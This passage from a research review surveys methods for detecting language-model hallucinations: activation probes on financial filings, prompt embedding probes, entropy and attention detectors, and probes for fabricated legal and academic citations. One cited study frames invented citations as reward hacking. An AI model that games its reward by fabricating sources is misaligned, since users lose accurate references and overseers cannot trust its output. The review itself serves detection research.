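| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 15% | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

Between 15 and 23 percent of the confident answers were wrong. Asking again would not have exposed them, because the model had already given the same figure nine times. On FinQA and TAT-QA combined, the probes scored 0.68 to 0.77 on confident answers, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output signals. The advantage is well established only on FinQA. On TAT-QA, each model had only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers, and for two of the three models the difference could be due to chance.

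Part of each probe's score probably comes from the wording of the questions and filings. Llama's 0.701 is much closer to the untrained network's 0.625 than to a perfect score, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Wang tested the untrained network on a pilot set of 800 questions, without separating confident answers or keeping documents apart.

The results in the column for probes before the answer support the same conclusion. These probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and they achieved most of the full probe's advantage. A signal that exists before the answer can't come from a particular mistake in it, such as dividing by the wrong year's revenue, and more likely reflects how hard the question is for the model. Reading the answer as well added about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama, so the evidence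 that the full probe detects the mistake itself is weaker than the headline scores suggest.

The probes outperformed the output signals most when the model found the right numbers but calculated wrongly, or when it got the sign wrong. Their lead was smaller when the model picked the wrong figure from the filing, and they had no consistent lead on errors of scale.

A probe trained on one collection worked badly on the other, even though both use real filings. Its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the new collection's own output signals. A drop of 0.12 from 0.75 would bring a probe back to the level of the untrained network. The probes therefore probably had not found a general sign of financial error.

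Other studies report AUROCs of 0.9 to 1.0 on factual recall questions. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), for example, reaches 0.998 on the HaluEval-QA question set and 1.000 on a synthetic one. Wang avoids concluding that errors in finance are harder to detect, because those studies used different questions, models, labels and methods. Some of the near-perfect scores may also come from easy material. HaluEval-QA and the synthetic set supply ready-made, labeled answers, so a probe could succeed partly by picking up differences in wording between the true and false ones.

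Even a probe with a modest score can help reviewers choose which answers to check. If they read the fifth of Qwen's FinQA answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong, they would find 45 percent of all the errors, compared with 37 percent using the model's own verdicts and 20 percent choosing at random. The probe needs the model's activations, so a company that rents a model over the internet could not use it.

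### Predicting an error before the answer

If much of the signal is present before the answer, a system could search for documents or abstain before writing something false. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) strengthen this early signal by inserting a few trainable vectors into the model's input, usually at the beginning, and training them together with the probe. The vectors have the same form as those that represent words, but they need not correspond to any word. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, ten vectors and a probe have about 45,000 trainable numbers in total, and the model's own weights stay fixed.

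They tested three Qwen3 models on trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice medical questions. The first comparison used activations taken after the answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the vectors raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medicine. The vectors made no clear difference for the smallest model on medicine, where both probes were close to chance at 0.51 and 0.52.

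Mrykhin and Malykh then moved the probe to a point before the answer. In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, the probe with vectors still did better than an ordinary linear probe with access to the finished answer. This supports the idea that a model's state after reading a question contains much of the information about whether it will answer correctly. The features that respond to familiar and unfamiliar names could be one source of this information, though Mrykhin and Malykh did not look for them.

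The inserted vectors change the activations that the probe reads, which makes the results harder to interpret. When a linear probe succeeds on an unmodified model, it shows that the information was already there in usable form. With trained vectors, the model may compute something it otherwise would not. The method may therefore detect hallucinations better but provide weaker evidence about how models normally work.

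Its alarm was also specific to the kind of question. When the researchers trained probes on two of the three subjects and tested them on the third, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63, with or without the vectors. This was a hard test because the subjects differ in both the form of the answers and the kind of mistake. Even so, the drop in performance resembles the one Wang found between two much more similar collections.

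### Different detectors for the two types

Semantic entropy should work best when a model lacks a fact, because the model will probably guess differently each time. But a model that misreads a document may misread it the same way every time. Hajji and colleagues tested this with six open models. For extrinsic hallucination, they used questions drawn from Wikipedia and prompts about nonexistent things, both from *HalluLens*. For intrinsic hallucination, they used passages that contradict themselves, contradict known facts or don't contain the answer.

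Semantic entropy was the best detector of the extrinsic errors and did poorly on the intrinsic ones. The better detectors of intrinsic errors used attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next. They build on an existing method called RAUQ, which updates a confidence value c after every token:

c(t) = α × p(t) + (1 − α) × a(t) × c(t − 1)

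Here p(t) is the probability the model gave to token t, a(t) is an attention weight, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the token's probability is 0.9 and the previous confidence was 0.8, then an attention weight of 0.4 gives a new confidence of 0.61, and a weight of 0.1 gives 0.49. The original method uses attention to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues also tried the average attention to all input tokens, on the theory that a model that gives little attention weight to a document is relying on memory.

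The researchers give detailed figures for one case, Qwen2.5 7B on passages that contradict themselves. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the version with attention to the input had 0.72. The difference between the methods is clear, but it gives little support to the theory about attention to the document, because the original version, which looks only at the previous token, scored 0.71. Averaging attention over the input and the answer together also gave 0.72. The researchers chose α to give the highest AUROC on these benchmarks, an advantage that semantic entropy did not have.

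*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of 46 uncertainty measures on three older models: Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2. The intrinsic test was RAGTruth, for which human annotators marked unsupported passages in summaries and other texts based on supplied documents. The extrinsic tests were the three *HalluLens* tasks.

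On the short Wikipedia questions, each of the six families of measures did better than chance on average, and those based on token probabilities did best. On RAGTruth, all six were much closer to chance. This is consistent with Hajji and colleagues' claim that uncertainty is a better guide to failed recall than to misuse of a document. It fits less well with their preference for attention, because no family stood out on RAGTruth.

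Length was one reason. In the larger Llama model, 27 percent of the shortest fifth of RAGTruth responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85 percent of the longest fifth. Counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 measures. The best attention measure, which reached 0.69, adds up values over all the tokens, so it tends to rise with length. Length does not explain everything, though, since two measures based on token probabilities still scored 0.64 to 0.75 in Mistral among responses of similar length.

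The difference between the RAGTruth and Wikipedia results could therefore have two causes. RAGTruth tests intrinsic hallucination and the Wikipedia test covers extrinsic hallucination, but RAGTruth responses also average nearly 200 tokens, while the Wikipedia answers are only a few words long. A long response can contain a single wrong phrase among many correct ones, and one uncertainty score for the whole response may not reflect it.

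Agnimo and colleagues also compared how the 46 measures ranked across tasks and across models, using a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.09 to 0.13 for the same model on different tasks, and 0.30 to 0.71 for the same task with different models. In half of the task pairs, both tasks were extrinsic, so the type of hallucination is probably not the only reason the rankings changed between tasks.

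RAGTruth's annotators also distinguished claims that conflict with the document from claims that have no basis in it. Only the first kind is intrinsic under the 2022 definitions, but both are under the newer ones. The measures ranked in much the same order on both kinds, so the newer boundary seems more useful for choosing a detector, at least in these three models.

Neither study shows that intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations have separate internal signatures. Both compare general measures of uncertainty, and neither trains a probe on labelled errors of one type and tests it on the other. Such a test would need answers of similar length, preferably about the same facts, such as revenue figures that the model recalls in one case and reads from a filing in the other. If a probe trained on recall errors failed to detect misreadings but still detected recall errors about other companies,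 that would be good evidence that the two types differ internally.

### Legal citations and quotations

None of the probe studies described here gives a separate score for legal citations, and none tests quotations.

Obeso and colleagues used 500 prompts about famous US court cases and about 1,000 that asked for references. They pooled the legal results with medicine, biography and references, and the linear probe for the 70B model had an AUROC of 0.89 on the combined set. They chose famous cases because models often refused to answer about lesser-known ones, which left few errors to learn from. Even a separate legal score would therefore have been weak evidence of how well the probe works on a case like *Hallett*.

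The closest result is in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, which trained a probe on citations that an 8-billion-parameter model produced when answering questions about federal case law, science and medicine. Of the 4,587 citations in the experiment, 2,363 were fabricated and the rest were real. The probe had an AUROC of 0.886 on citations from questions it had not seen.

Difficulty explains little of this score. A classifier based on how readily the model's base version cites anything for a question reached only 0.522, though this measure of difficulty was coarse, with just five levels. The result also pools three subjects, so if the model invented more citations in one subject than in another, a probe could gain part of its score by recognising the subject. Scores for law alone would show how much this matters.

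The same study tried a probe for general truthfulness, trained on 4,026 true and false statements. It scored 0.947 on similar statements but 0.434 on citations, which is within the range for probes with shuffled labels. A probe that can tell true statements from false ones may thus be useless for telling real citations from invented ones. The study does not conclude that the model "knows" which of its citations are fake.

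Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, found that hallucination signals can be even narrower. They trained a separate probe on Qwen2.5 32B for each part of a computer science reference: authors, title, journal or conference, year and digital identifier. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own part when tested on research topics that were not in its training data. On the other parts, the probes scored 0.46 to 0.59, close to chance.

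The probe for the year did best at layer 2 of 64 and got worse in later layers. Activations that early in the network still depend heavily on the tokens themselves, so the probe may have learned which years tend to be wrong rather than anything about recall. The probe for authors did best at layer 46. An untrained network would be a useful control for both probes.

Chen and colleagues selected individual neurons associated with errors in each part and changed their strength. Strengthening these neurons produced more hallucinations, and suppressing them improved accuracy, while suppressing random neurons did not. This is evidence that the selected neurons contribute to the errors, which probe scores cannot show.

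If the wording, speaker and source of a quotation behave like the parts of a reference, a probe trained to detect invented wording might miss a genuine sentence credited to the wrong judge. Misattribution is also a problem for probes that look for invented entities, because only the connection between the judge and the sentence is false. Obeso and colleagues name such false connections as a main limitation of their method. It would also apply to a real case cited for a rule it doesn't contain.

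Researchers could fill the gap with the kind of federal cases that Dahl and colleagues sampled. They would ask an open model for each opinion's author and citation and a short quotation from it, then check the answers against the opinions. They would train a separate probe for each of the three parts, with no case appearing in both the training and test sets. Sorting the results by how often the model's training data mentions each case would show whether the internal signal of error grows stronger as cases become rarer or is weakest for half-familiar ones.
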